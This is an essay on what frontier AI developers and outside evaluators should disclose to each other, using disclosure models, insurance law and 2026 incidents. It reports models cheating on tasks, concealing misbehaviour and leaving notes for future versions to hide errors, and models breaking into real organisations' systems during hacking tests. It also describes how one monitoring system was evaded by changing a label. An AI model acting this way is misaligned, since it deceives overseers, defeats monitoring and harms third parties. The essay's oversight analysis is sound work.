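When *q* is 0.5, the threshold *t* is about 0.41. Of 1,000 developers, 500 have no result and about 207 of the others hide theirs. The average quality of these roughly 707 silent developers is about 0.41, so a developer with a result of 0.40 prefers to stay silent. The threshold falls to 0.24 when *q* is 0.9 and to 0.09 when *q* is 0.99. Since all scores are equally likely, each threshold is also the share of existing results that developers withhold.

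An inventory of records helps by raising *q*. An evaluator that has seen "deception tests, March checkpoint" on a list is nearly certain that the results exist, so the developer can no longer pass off its silence as having nothing to show. The inventory also protects an honest developer that never ran the test, because the evaluator can see why the developer is silent. But the list has to be close to complete, because even at *q* = 0.9, developers in the model withhold almost a quarter of their results.

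Real evaluations differ from Dye's model in several ways, most of which make disclosure harder. In the model, the developer knows exactly how good its evidence is, while a real one may hold an alarming log that nobody has read. The model's only innocent reason for silence is having nothing to show, but real developers also withhold things to protect trade secrets or security. A developer with a bad result can therefore claim confidentiality even when everyone knows the result exists. Developers can also avoid creating bad evidence by not running the test. The model has a single result that anyone can read easily, while a real evaluator faces thousands of records that may point in different directions. The exact thresholds are therefore a poor guide to any actual company, but the model is useful for showing that a developer is under pressure to reveal evidence when others are certain it exists.

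### Standard lists

The easiest remedy is a standard list of what evaluators normally receive. With such a list, a new evaluator can draw on other people's experience and easily notice a missing item. Charnock and colleagues included one in the three access levels they proposed in January 2026, which range from AL1 (the shallowest) to AL3 (the deepest). Each level comes with four types of information.

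| Information | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; topics with dangerous uses left in; subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | The model's standing instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
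| Internal tests | Assertions about results, including conflicting ones | Detailed descriptions of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | Which ones exist, how they work and how well they perform | Nothing | Thresholds that trigger them, data used in safety training, rules on employees' access |

The most valuable entry in the first column for an evaluator who doesn't know what to ask is the one on internal tests, because the developer has to say whether it has conflicting results. The blanks under AL2 show a weakness in the list. Charnock and colleagues based its levels partly on what companies had already disclosed, and no frontier developer appeared to have disclosed more about training data than AL1 covers. A list based on current practice can make the usual disclosures easier to enforce, but it won't tell evaluators about things developers have never shared.

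Lists also go out of date. The January list was for testing dangerous capabilities and did not include logs of the agents that developers use in their own work. By September, after such agents had attacked Hugging Face, Charnock and colleagues were recommending that evaluators examine those logs, along with records of changes to agents' permissions and evidence of how staff handled warnings.

Another way to organise a list is by where in the company the information comes from. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort 24 sources into four categories:

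- Structural sources show how the company intends to govern itself. They include organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements by management.
- Procedural sources, such as process documents, internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts its policies into effect.
- Operational sources show what staff do from day to day. The reviewer may interview them, attend their meetings or follow a task from start to finish.
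- Technical sources come from the models and the systems around them, and include test results, logs and monitoring tools.

These categories work well as a search plan. An organisation chart contains little confidential information, but it shows an evaluator which teams exist. The head of a team can then explain what reports it writes, and one of those reports may refer to the log that contains the answer to the evaluator's question. The evaluator needs to go beyond the chart because Homewood and colleagues warn that structural sources are too general to show where practice departs from policy.

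### Inventories

An inventory lists the records a particular developer has, rather than those developers usually have. It gives each record's title, date and owner, with a line about its subject but none of its contents. Similarly, in American civil litigation, a party that withholds a document as legally privileged has to describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim. An equivalent rule would help an assessor at OpenAI, which can withhold material to protect its intellectual property, because the assessor could at least contest the withholding of a document that had been described.

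Evaluators already publish part of what an inventory would contain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists the non-public evidence METR received. Anthropic had supplied an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from a staff survey on model use, with details of how it followed up with participants. Readers can't tell from this list what other evidence Anthropic had, such as the remaining monitoring results, but an inventory would show them.

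Someone inside the company has to compile it. An internal audit team would be a natural choice because it reports to the board and should be able to see everything. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply the same four categories of information to such teams and note that companies sometimes outsource some or all of the work.

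The evaluator can't easily tell whether the inventory is complete, but it can check for gaps. If an engineer mentions a report in conversation, the evaluator can see whether the inventory includes it, much as a financial auditor might trace a delivery note to the accounts. One missing entry would cast doubt on the rest of the inventory. Gaps won't always be deliberate, because companies don't record everything about themselves. METR found, for instance, that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their use of computing power.

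A more serious problem is that an inventory gives staff a reason to write less down. Charnock and colleagues point out that once a company has shared board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, a court may be able to compel their disclosure. The best protection is to create entries automatically. Testing software can log each test when it starts, before anyone knows whether the result will be embarrassing. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, for much the same reason.

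### Asking the staff

Interviews can reveal information that nobody wrote down. An evaluator who doesn't know about the escape can still ask, "What worries you that we haven't asked about?", and the engineer who fixed it in an afternoon can describe it. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who can compare official accounts with what staff say can also be more confident that the company isn't withholding something important.

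But employees may censor themselves. According to Homewood and colleagues, they may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or want to protect their pay. Pay could be a strong motive at a company whose staff hold shares that would lose value after a bad finding. People may also respond to an evaluator's presence by moving sensitive conversations to places where the evaluator can't see them.

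Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys, whistleblower protections and explicit instructions about what staff should share. Of these, the instructions may best help staff who want to cooperate but don't know whether they are allowed to. By contrast, OpenAI's list of employees approved to talk to Apollo restricts who can share information.

Interviews are a more reliable source of leads than of proof, so an evaluator still needs a log or a formal answer to back up what it hears.

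### Attestations

With an attestation, the evaluator writes a precise statement about what it needs to rule out, and the developer searches its own records before confirming or refusing to confirm it. The evaluator doesn't have to name any documents, because the developer knows from the statement what to look for.

METR tried this in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered, and says the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested, among other things, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. To confirm this, someone at OpenAI had to compare the two sets of results, which METR could not have done itself.

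METR's Lucas Sato said that the published version left out some of the checklist's details and specific language, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. The exact language matters to anyone else relying on the answers. A statement that nothing "contradicts" a finding might cover every test OpenAI had run, or only those that resembled METR's. If OpenAI had a worrying result in an area METR never examined, it could truthfully say that nothing contradicted METR's findings.

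For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR wrote a detailed questionnaire and sent it to the four companies it was assessing. The questions covered their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. METR also interviewed staff, received private reports of incidents and placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this breadth and depth allowed it to limit its estimate of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR reused the questionnaire when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so OpenAI only had to update its answers to the key claims. Repeating the same questions also lets an evaluator notice when a company changes an answer or stops giving one.

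METR's conclusions also drew on what it called "noteworthy" absences of evidence. For example, it reported that it was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Under Dye's model, this absence means a lot if a company that saw such behaviour would almost certainly have told METR, but much less if the company might have kept quiet or never looked.

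The value of an attestation depends on its wording and on the search behind it. METR's case for monitoring models by reading their written reasoning rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not *intentionally* trained that reasoning to look legible. But Charnock and colleagues point out that errors in the training setup can also pressure a model to be less open in its reasoning. A company could make such an error without noticing and still answer truthfully about its intentions. A better attestation would also cover accidents, and would state which training runs the company had checked, how, and who had signed the answer.

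Financial auditors also collect signed statements from management, but they don't treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. Brundage and colleagues apply the same principle in ranking AI audits by four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Evaluators will therefore have to accept some answers on trust for now, and an attestation at least identifies who was responsible if an answer turns out to be false.

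### Searching as an employee would

An evaluator with employee-level access can search a company's documents itself, follow links between them and find things it wouldn't have known to ask for.

Placing an evaluator inside a company can also uncover things that the company doesn't know. In March 2026, the METR researcher inside Anthropic found that one monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting removed the label, so the traffic was no longer monitored. A bug also kept the system from monitoring helper agents that other agents had started. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could not have disclosed these flaws under a duty to volunteer information, because it had not discovered them, and an inventory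 would not have included them, because no record described them.

Even employees can't see everything in a company that restricts sensitive projects to small teams. Searching also takes skill, because a search for "sandbagging" will miss a report that describes an "unexplained drop in scores". Broad access also makes evaluators more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing that risk by supervising evaluators, separating them from unrelated operations and limiting what they can take off site.

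In *Embedded Assessments*, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators the same access as employees who do comparable work. They also recommend that a developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share the reason. This would help an evaluator who only suspects that some evidence exists. A developer that writes, "We can't show you that report because it describes our chip designs," has confirmed that the report exists. The evaluator can then ask for a version without the chip designs, or mention the refusal as a limit on its conclusions.

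### A duty to volunteer what matters

Employee-level access is rare, so most evaluators will depend on developers to volunteer information. A duty to do so can work if it covers only information material to the evaluator's conclusion. But the duty is hard to apply in a large company, where knowledge is spread across many employees. An engineer may know about a failed test that the staff dealing with the evaluator have never heard of.

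British insurance law deals with a very similar problem. A business that wants to insure a factory knows far more about it than the insurer does, and the insurer can't ask about a hazard it has never imagined. The Insurance Act 2015 therefore requires the business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know or, failing that, enough information to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions.

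This second route would suit AI evaluations well. A developer might not realise how an odd result bears on the evaluator's question, but it could still say, "Scores on our deception tests fell sharply halfway through training, and we haven't established why." A competent evaluator would then know to ask for the data. The developer would not need to understand the result or send every file related to it.

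The Act also requires the business to make its disclosure "reasonably clear and accessible" to a prudent insurer, so it can't satisfy the duty by burying the important fact in a mass of documents. The business counts as knowing what its senior managers and the people responsible for its insurance know. It also ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, so it can't benefit from not asking its own staff. A contract with an evaluator could name the people whose knowledge counts, such as the heads of training, safety and security, and specify which teams those people must consult.

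The Act's remedies depend on the seriousness of the fault. Under the older law, an insurer could cancel a policy and refuse every claim because of an innocent omission. Now the insurer has to show that it would have refused the contract, or agreed to it only on different terms, if it had received a fair presentation. If the business acted deliberately or recklessly, the insurer may treat the policy as void, refuse all claims and keep the premium. For lesser faults, an insurer that would have refused the contract can treat the policy as void but must return the premium. If it would have imposed other terms, those terms apply. If it charged £10,000 but would have charged £20,000, it can pay half of each claim.

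An evaluator's contract could follow the same pattern. If the developer omitted information innocently, it might have to provide that information and pay for the extra work. If the developer was careless, the evaluator might also disclose the omission and lower its stated confidence. If the developer hid the information deliberately, the evaluator could withdraw its conclusion and say why. Grading the responses this way would make evaluators more willing to complain, since they could report a small failure without ending the relationship. It should also make developers more willing to admit mistakes.

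Evaluators can also encourage disclosure through the conclusions they draw. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol described incidents in which the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, including some that OpenAI had shared with METR. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI could also catch more dangerous tendencies. A developer that expects evaluators to interpret disclosures this way has less reason to fear volunteering bad news. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection.

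The comparison with insurance is limited because there is no consensus on what a prudent evaluator would want to know. Courts can decide this for insurers because insurers have priced similar risks for centuries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on the protocols or scope of external assessments, or on how companies should disclose and act on the results. The standard lists would help, because a developer could hardly claim that an item on a widely used list was immaterial.

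The insurer also has an advantage that an evaluator cannot get through better drafting, because it usually learns of an omission when a claim arrives, before it has paid. By the time an evaluator discovers an omission, the developer may already have released the model.

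## What evaluators owe developers, and what they have reason to withhold

Developers can also learn about problems with an evaluation too late. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations while Irregular, an outside firm, was testing how well they could hack. Anthropic and OpenAI had understood that these tests had no internet connection, but they did have one, and nobody noticed for months.

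An evaluator owes the developer an accurate description of the test environment, prompt reports of dangerous findings, and protection for the secrets it receives. But a test can lose its value if the developer sees it in advance, so the duty to disclose can't cover everything the evaluator knows.

### Needs, methods and interests

Evaluators should give a reason when they request access, because the same access can serve different purposes. For example, evaluators often ask for the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that these probabilities let an evaluator get a precise result without asking the model the same question many times. Someone could also use them to work out details of the model's design. A developer that learns the reason early has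 time to agree a contract that forbids this second use.

The developer also has to be able to interpret the result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from Canada's innovation department for an international network of government testing bodies. At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to disclose what the test was for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflicts of interest. In its example of uncertainty, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly but could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 on a new set of similar questions, so a second model that scores 87 isn't necessarily better.

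To address conflicts of interest, ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the company whose model they test. That helps the public, which worries that an evaluator may be too close to the developer. The developer worries instead that the evaluator also works for its competitors. Irregular was testing models for four rivals at once, so a disclosure to each should have covered its work for the other three.

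### What an evaluator may keep back

How much an evaluator should disclose depends on who will receive the information. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. An evaluator that finds a way past a model's safeguards should keep the method from the public and send it to the developer, which has to fix the flaw. If the test questions contain instructions for making weapons, the evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps offer harmless made-up examples.

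The developer is the party most able to spoil a test by learning the questions. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a certain type of problem, and 20 of a test's 100 questions are in its training data. If the model has memorised those 20 and solves 60 per cent of the other 80, it scores 68 instead of 60. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the evaluator's questions pass through the developer's servers and a later training run may use stored records of how people used the model.

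An evaluator can look for such leaks by keeping some questions secret and comparing the model's scores on the secret and published questions. In this example, the model would get about 60 per cent of the secret questions right. With only 100 questions in each set, a gap of eight points could easily be chance, but with 1,000 in each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. ISED adds that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to hold back a large share to reduce the risk substantially.

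A developer can also exploit knowledge of how the evaluator measures something. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Software in certain cars recognised official emissions tests from steering wheel position, speed and other signals, and the emission controls worked properly only during those tests. An AI developer could do this more easily, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and controls the model throughout.

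The same is true of questions to staff. If an embedded evaluator announces in advance that she will ask about unmonitored AI agents, the company may start monitoring every agent before she asks. That makes the company safer, but she learns little about its ordinary practice.

A developer can't search its records for relevant evidence without knowing what the evaluator is investigating. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to start by disclosing the topic and the kinds of records it needs, but not the specific questions. After the test, it would explain its method in full, withholding only the questions it plans to reuse.

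### The mutual privacy argument

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict in terms of overlapping sets of information. A privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs information that the developer wants to withhold. The problem is mutual when the developer also needs information that the evaluator wants to withhold.

Their argument that this happens in practice, and that it matters, runs roughly as follows:

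1. Evaluators need information that developers have good reason to protect, such as the contents of training data and the inner workings of the model.
2. Evaluators have good reason to hide their test questions, and sometimes their methods, from developers.
3. Developers need assurance that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and keeping secrets safe.
4. To get that assurance, developers may want to watch the evaluators at work, which can reveal the tests.
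5. If the evaluator has too little information, or can't be sure the test stayed secret, its results are unreliable.
6. Effective evaluation of a proprietary model therefore has to protect the privacy of both sides.

They also claim that existing methods mostly protect the developer. Evaluators usually reach the model through the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle record everything they do. Some developers offer not to keep records, as OpenAI did for the outside teams that tested GPT-5, but evaluators have to trust them. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, were unwilling to rely on trust, so they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

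Proposals for more secure testing had the same bias. Bucknall and colleagues cite one design in which the developer must read and approve all of the evaluator's code, and others in which the tests run entirely on the developer's machines. They attribute part of this neglect to bargaining power, since outside evaluation is voluntary and a developer that dislikes the evaluator's terms can decline it. They warn that a badly written legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and put the security of models at risk.

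One objection is that secrecy about tests makes bad evaluations harder to detect. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could check evaluators' quality without publishing their tests, and that evaluators could be more open in less sensitive fields. Another is that developers who know about a test can help improve it. In 2023, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the group now called METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give the evaluator more information about the model, even though it will sometimes spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

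Evaluators have the strongest case for withholding test questions, because disclosing them is clearly harmful and the developer rarely needs to see them. The fourth premise is weaker, since a developer can get some assurance in other ways, such as an independent check of the evaluator's security.

### Checking a fact without seeing the data

Bucknall and colleagues discuss three ways to protect both sides. The simplest is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

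Other methods rely on hardware and mathematics. One uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would load its model and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted. The chip would issue a signed record of exactly which program it was running, so both sides could confirm that the program would release only the score. Each would then supply the key to its own data, and the test would run inside the enclave.

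A 2024 demonstration partly achieved this. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could run only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and it showed the evaluator the model's architecture but not its weights. Fixed questions are the easiest case because only a score has to leave the enclave. An evaluator who follows up on odd answers would need to see those answers too. Both sides also have to trust the company that made the chip.

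A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she would be guessing, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

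The developer would first give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. It would then return each answer with a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted weights produced it. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer also supplied proofs for the version on sale, it couldn't secretly have one version tested and sell another.

But the developer would still see the evaluator's questions. Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that existing designs assumed the developer could see the whole audit, and they knew of no work that would let a developer prove it wasn't recording the questions. The proofs also take far more computing power than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

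Digital fingerprints can protect the developer with less effort. The evaluator can send the developer a fingerprint of the questions and scoring rules before the test, and later give an intermediary the originals to check against it. Changing a single character would produce a different fingerprint, so if they match, the developer would know that the evaluator hadn't rewritten the test after seeing the answers.

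### The misconfigured tests of 2026

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and asks models to break into them to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online.

Anthropic attributed the internet access to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and also to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Irregular might have meant to provide access without making this clear to Anthropic, or both companies might have wanted a sealed environment that someone set up wrongly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional, but argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Neither account includes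 what the companies had told each other about the network before the tests began. If both companies had approved a written description of the environment, it would have been much easier to tell who was at fault.

Anthropic was the first to notice three incidents in its own test runs, the earliest from April. It began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 runs and had found all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had detected the activity. It could not at first reach the third. Irregular contacted OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026).

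Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) linked Meta's case to the same firm, Irregular, on 7 August. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google came last. Irregular then confirmed that all four cases had the same cause and said it had told the relevant developers in late July. This fits Anthropic's account if Anthropic told Irregular and Irregular told the other developers.

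| Developer | How it learned | Public disclosure or confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | By 7 August |
| Google | Notice from Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | Around 18 September |

Once somebody noticed an incident, private notification therefore followed quickly, but the public waited up to seven weeks. In August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular declined to give details when asked whether other clients had been affected. Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. CyberScoop covered that report in mid-August, about a month before Google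 confirmed its case.

Detection was slow partly because the failures were rare. Irregular said they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Security software was little help, because a model taking a hacking test looks suspicious even when it is doing what it should. Irregular's evaluations also typically had a turnaround of only 48 to 72 hours.

In September, Anthropic disclosed that its first internal search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff had found it in August while collecting transcripts to give METR for an independent investigation. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

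Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the models appeared to attack real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had been biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and it regretted making such strong claims so early. Any duty to report quickly should therefore come with a duty to correct the report later. METR's agreement gives it an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to employees who may share confidential information.

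The two companies disagree on what to count. Irregular described a single issue from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record quoted a critic, Woodward, who objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". If a contract required the evaluator to report every "incident", Irregular could argue that one notice was enough, even though several organisations had suffered separate break-ins.

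### What each side changed

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. The evaluation's fictional company had the same name as a real one, so Irregular also plans to check for such matches before every run. It promised a white paper on safe testing and proposed that companies agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts.

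OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and how the parties notify each other of incidents. It gave no terms that an evaluator could hold it to.

Anthropic went further. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under the practices described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

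- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each evaluation.
- The evaluator first has the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved within the permitted limits.
- The instructions tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
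- An automatic monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a human and ends the exercise if the model exceeds its limits.

These terms are specific enough for a developer to notice and prove many breaches, especially if the evaluator must record each check. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. It had reason to, since it conceded that it could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November the company said it had temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access.

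The case also counts against giving evaluators a very strong right to privacy. Anthropic found the break-ins by reading transcripts of tests that Irregular had built. Irregular had not noticed the problem itself, and if it had been able to hide those tests completely, Anthropic would have had nothing to search. The monitoring rule could preserve more of that privacy, because the evaluator runs the monitor and needs to tell the developer only when something has gone wrong. But evaluators should always disclose the details of the network, such as what it connects to and who has checked those connections, because keeping them secret has little value.

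### Reporting dangerous findings

In a separate case that summer, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. It had set a boundary for the exercise but had not explicitly told the models how they could use the open internet. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and it contained the activity within about an hour. Of the 19 events the institute identified, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute noticed the problem much faster than Irregular did, but it didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after detecting it.

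A standard report could save some of that time. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed one based on the way security researchers report software bugs. The reporter identifies the system and version, explains what the flaw is, when it appeared and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it seems to violate. The form also covers how serious and widespread the flaw is and whom it could affect, with further questions if it has already caused harm. They also proposed legal protection for testers who act in good faith.

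Longpre and colleagues also want a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. In Irregular's case, such a system could have sent one report to all four developers at once. An evaluator with a dangerous finding would do better to report it through this system than in a long final report, because the developer could start on a fix while the rest of the evaluation continued.

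### Protecting what developers hand over

Evaluators with deep access are attractive targets for thieves. METR sorts its data by sensitivity, from published results up to facts about training and internal incidents, and keeps the more sensitive material behind internal barriers. METR had two security incidents in 2026 that tested these arrangements.

METR estimates that the attackers who stole its key in March used about $600,000 of computing over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests routinely use large amounts of computing and produce strange errors. The developer had granted the computing for free, so no bill alerted METR, and there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. After discovering the theft, METR alerted the developer and kept it informed. The developer could have protected both sides by offering a spending limit.

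The May incident came closer to exposing the developers' secrets. METR had accidentally put some sensitive data about models in a database meant for less sensitive material, and a bug meant outsiders could read it. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug. It has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a head of security and increased its monitoring.

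METR showed its account to several of the companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response. METR doesn't say in the account when it told the developers whose data had been in the database. Those developers had the most to lose from a leak and could hardly have detected one from outside.

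## When information must arrive

Complete and accurate information can still arrive too late to use. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit to OpenAI. A duty to share therefore needs to specify when information is due as well as what it must include, and the right deadline depends on the stage of the work.

### Four moments

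Before the two sides settle the scope, the evaluator needs to know which versions of the model exist, what tools the model can use, when the developer hopes to release it and how best to run it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better in long hacking exercises when the software running it condensed earlier steps to keep the important details available. An evaluator who learns this after testing has to repeat the work or publish a score that is too low. The developer needs the evaluator's technical requirements and staff names just as early, because security checks can otherwise take up days meant for testing.

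An evaluator can do a lot before it receives the model. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the institute designed and reviewed its tests and drafted its reports in advance so that it could start testing at once.

Once testing starts, the evaluator needs answers, transcripts and conversations with the engineers who know the model best. If these come late, it may never ask the follow-up questions they would have prompted. The developer needs the evaluator's advice while there is still time to act on it. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations on gpt-oss, and METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One concerned a test of laboratory procedures that had overestimated performance in an earlier version. OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. After release, the same advice could have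 corrected the published scores but not reversed the decision to release the model, because nobody can recall a model that anyone can download.

In the last days before release, the evaluator needs the final version of the model and a list of what has changed since the version it tested. The developer needs the findings early enough to fix any problems before launch, or it will have to either delay the launch or release a model with a known flaw. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside tests were often run only at this stage. Apollo considers this too late, and argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

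After release, the developer and the evaluator need to tell each other when the model changes or new facts emerge. The developer may connect the model to new tools, or the evaluator may discover an error in its scoring. If this information arrives late, customers and governments keep relying on a conclusion that no longer holds. Testing before release can't remove this problem. OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Failures by an internal model had already led it to build new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

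### How long evaluators have had

Some models receive no outside testing before release. When evaluators do get early access, they usually have days.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | One week |
| Apollo and the UK institute's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | A week or less |
| Irregular's hacking tests (2026) | Typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours |
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Five business days |
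| METR researcher inside Anthropic (2026) | Three weeks |
| Transluce inside OpenAI (from December 2026) | Six weeks |
| Apollo inside OpenAI (announced November 2026) | Four months |

The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others, because embedded evaluators examine a company's monitoring, training or tests and do not have to assess one model before its launch. For testing before release, Charnock and colleagues include a category of more than 20 business days, but in January 2026 they found no developer that appeared to have gone beyond 20. The EU's code of practice considers 20 business days the minimum appropriate for most evaluations.

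Some researchers argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. Such evaluators can use existing tests but usually lack the time to design new ones or rerun those that failed. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that even its lightest, automated tests took one to two weeks, including checking and reporting the results. Its most thorough work, which could include expert attacks on the safeguards and experiments with human users, could take several weeks. Better software has probably shortened some of this work since then, but five business days still looks very tight.

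Evaluators who are short of time often cut back on checking first. When METR tested GPT-5.4, its initial results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A team without time for this review would have published a figure more than twice as high.

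Developers have practical reasons for keeping the window short. Someone has to set up secure access, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, and the staff who can do this may be busy preparing the launch. More time with an unreleased model also gives evaluators more opportunity to leak or misuse it. A long window can delay the release, or require evaluators to start on an early version that differs from the one customers will use.

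Some of these burdens are avoidable. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms (which would save negotiating time), one staff member to coordinate the work, and accounts that expire automatically. The release date is a weaker excuse for late access, because the developer sets it. A company that plans to launch on 1 June can give evaluators access on 1 May or 25 May, and the launch date alone doesn't explain choosing the later one.

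### Why follow-up takes so long

Suppose a developer takes two days to answer each request and the evaluator takes one day to analyse the answer, so a full round takes three days. The evaluator also needs two days at the end to write up its findings. A five-day window then allows one round, and a 20-day window allows six.

In general, if the window lasts *W* days, writing takes *w*, each answer takes *r* and each analysis takes *a*, the number of full rounds is

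(*W* − *w*) / (*r* + *a*), rounded down.

| Days the developer takes to answer | Rounds in 5 days | Rounds in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the evaluator can look for itself) | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |

The evaluator could send 30 requests on the first morning, so a short window limits the depth of an inquiry more than its breadth. Depth is important when each answer reveals what to ask next. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a finding by OpenAI that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider who knew nothing of this might take four rounds to understand it:

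1. The evaluator asks for the results of honesty tests throughout training, which show a sudden drop at one checkpoint.
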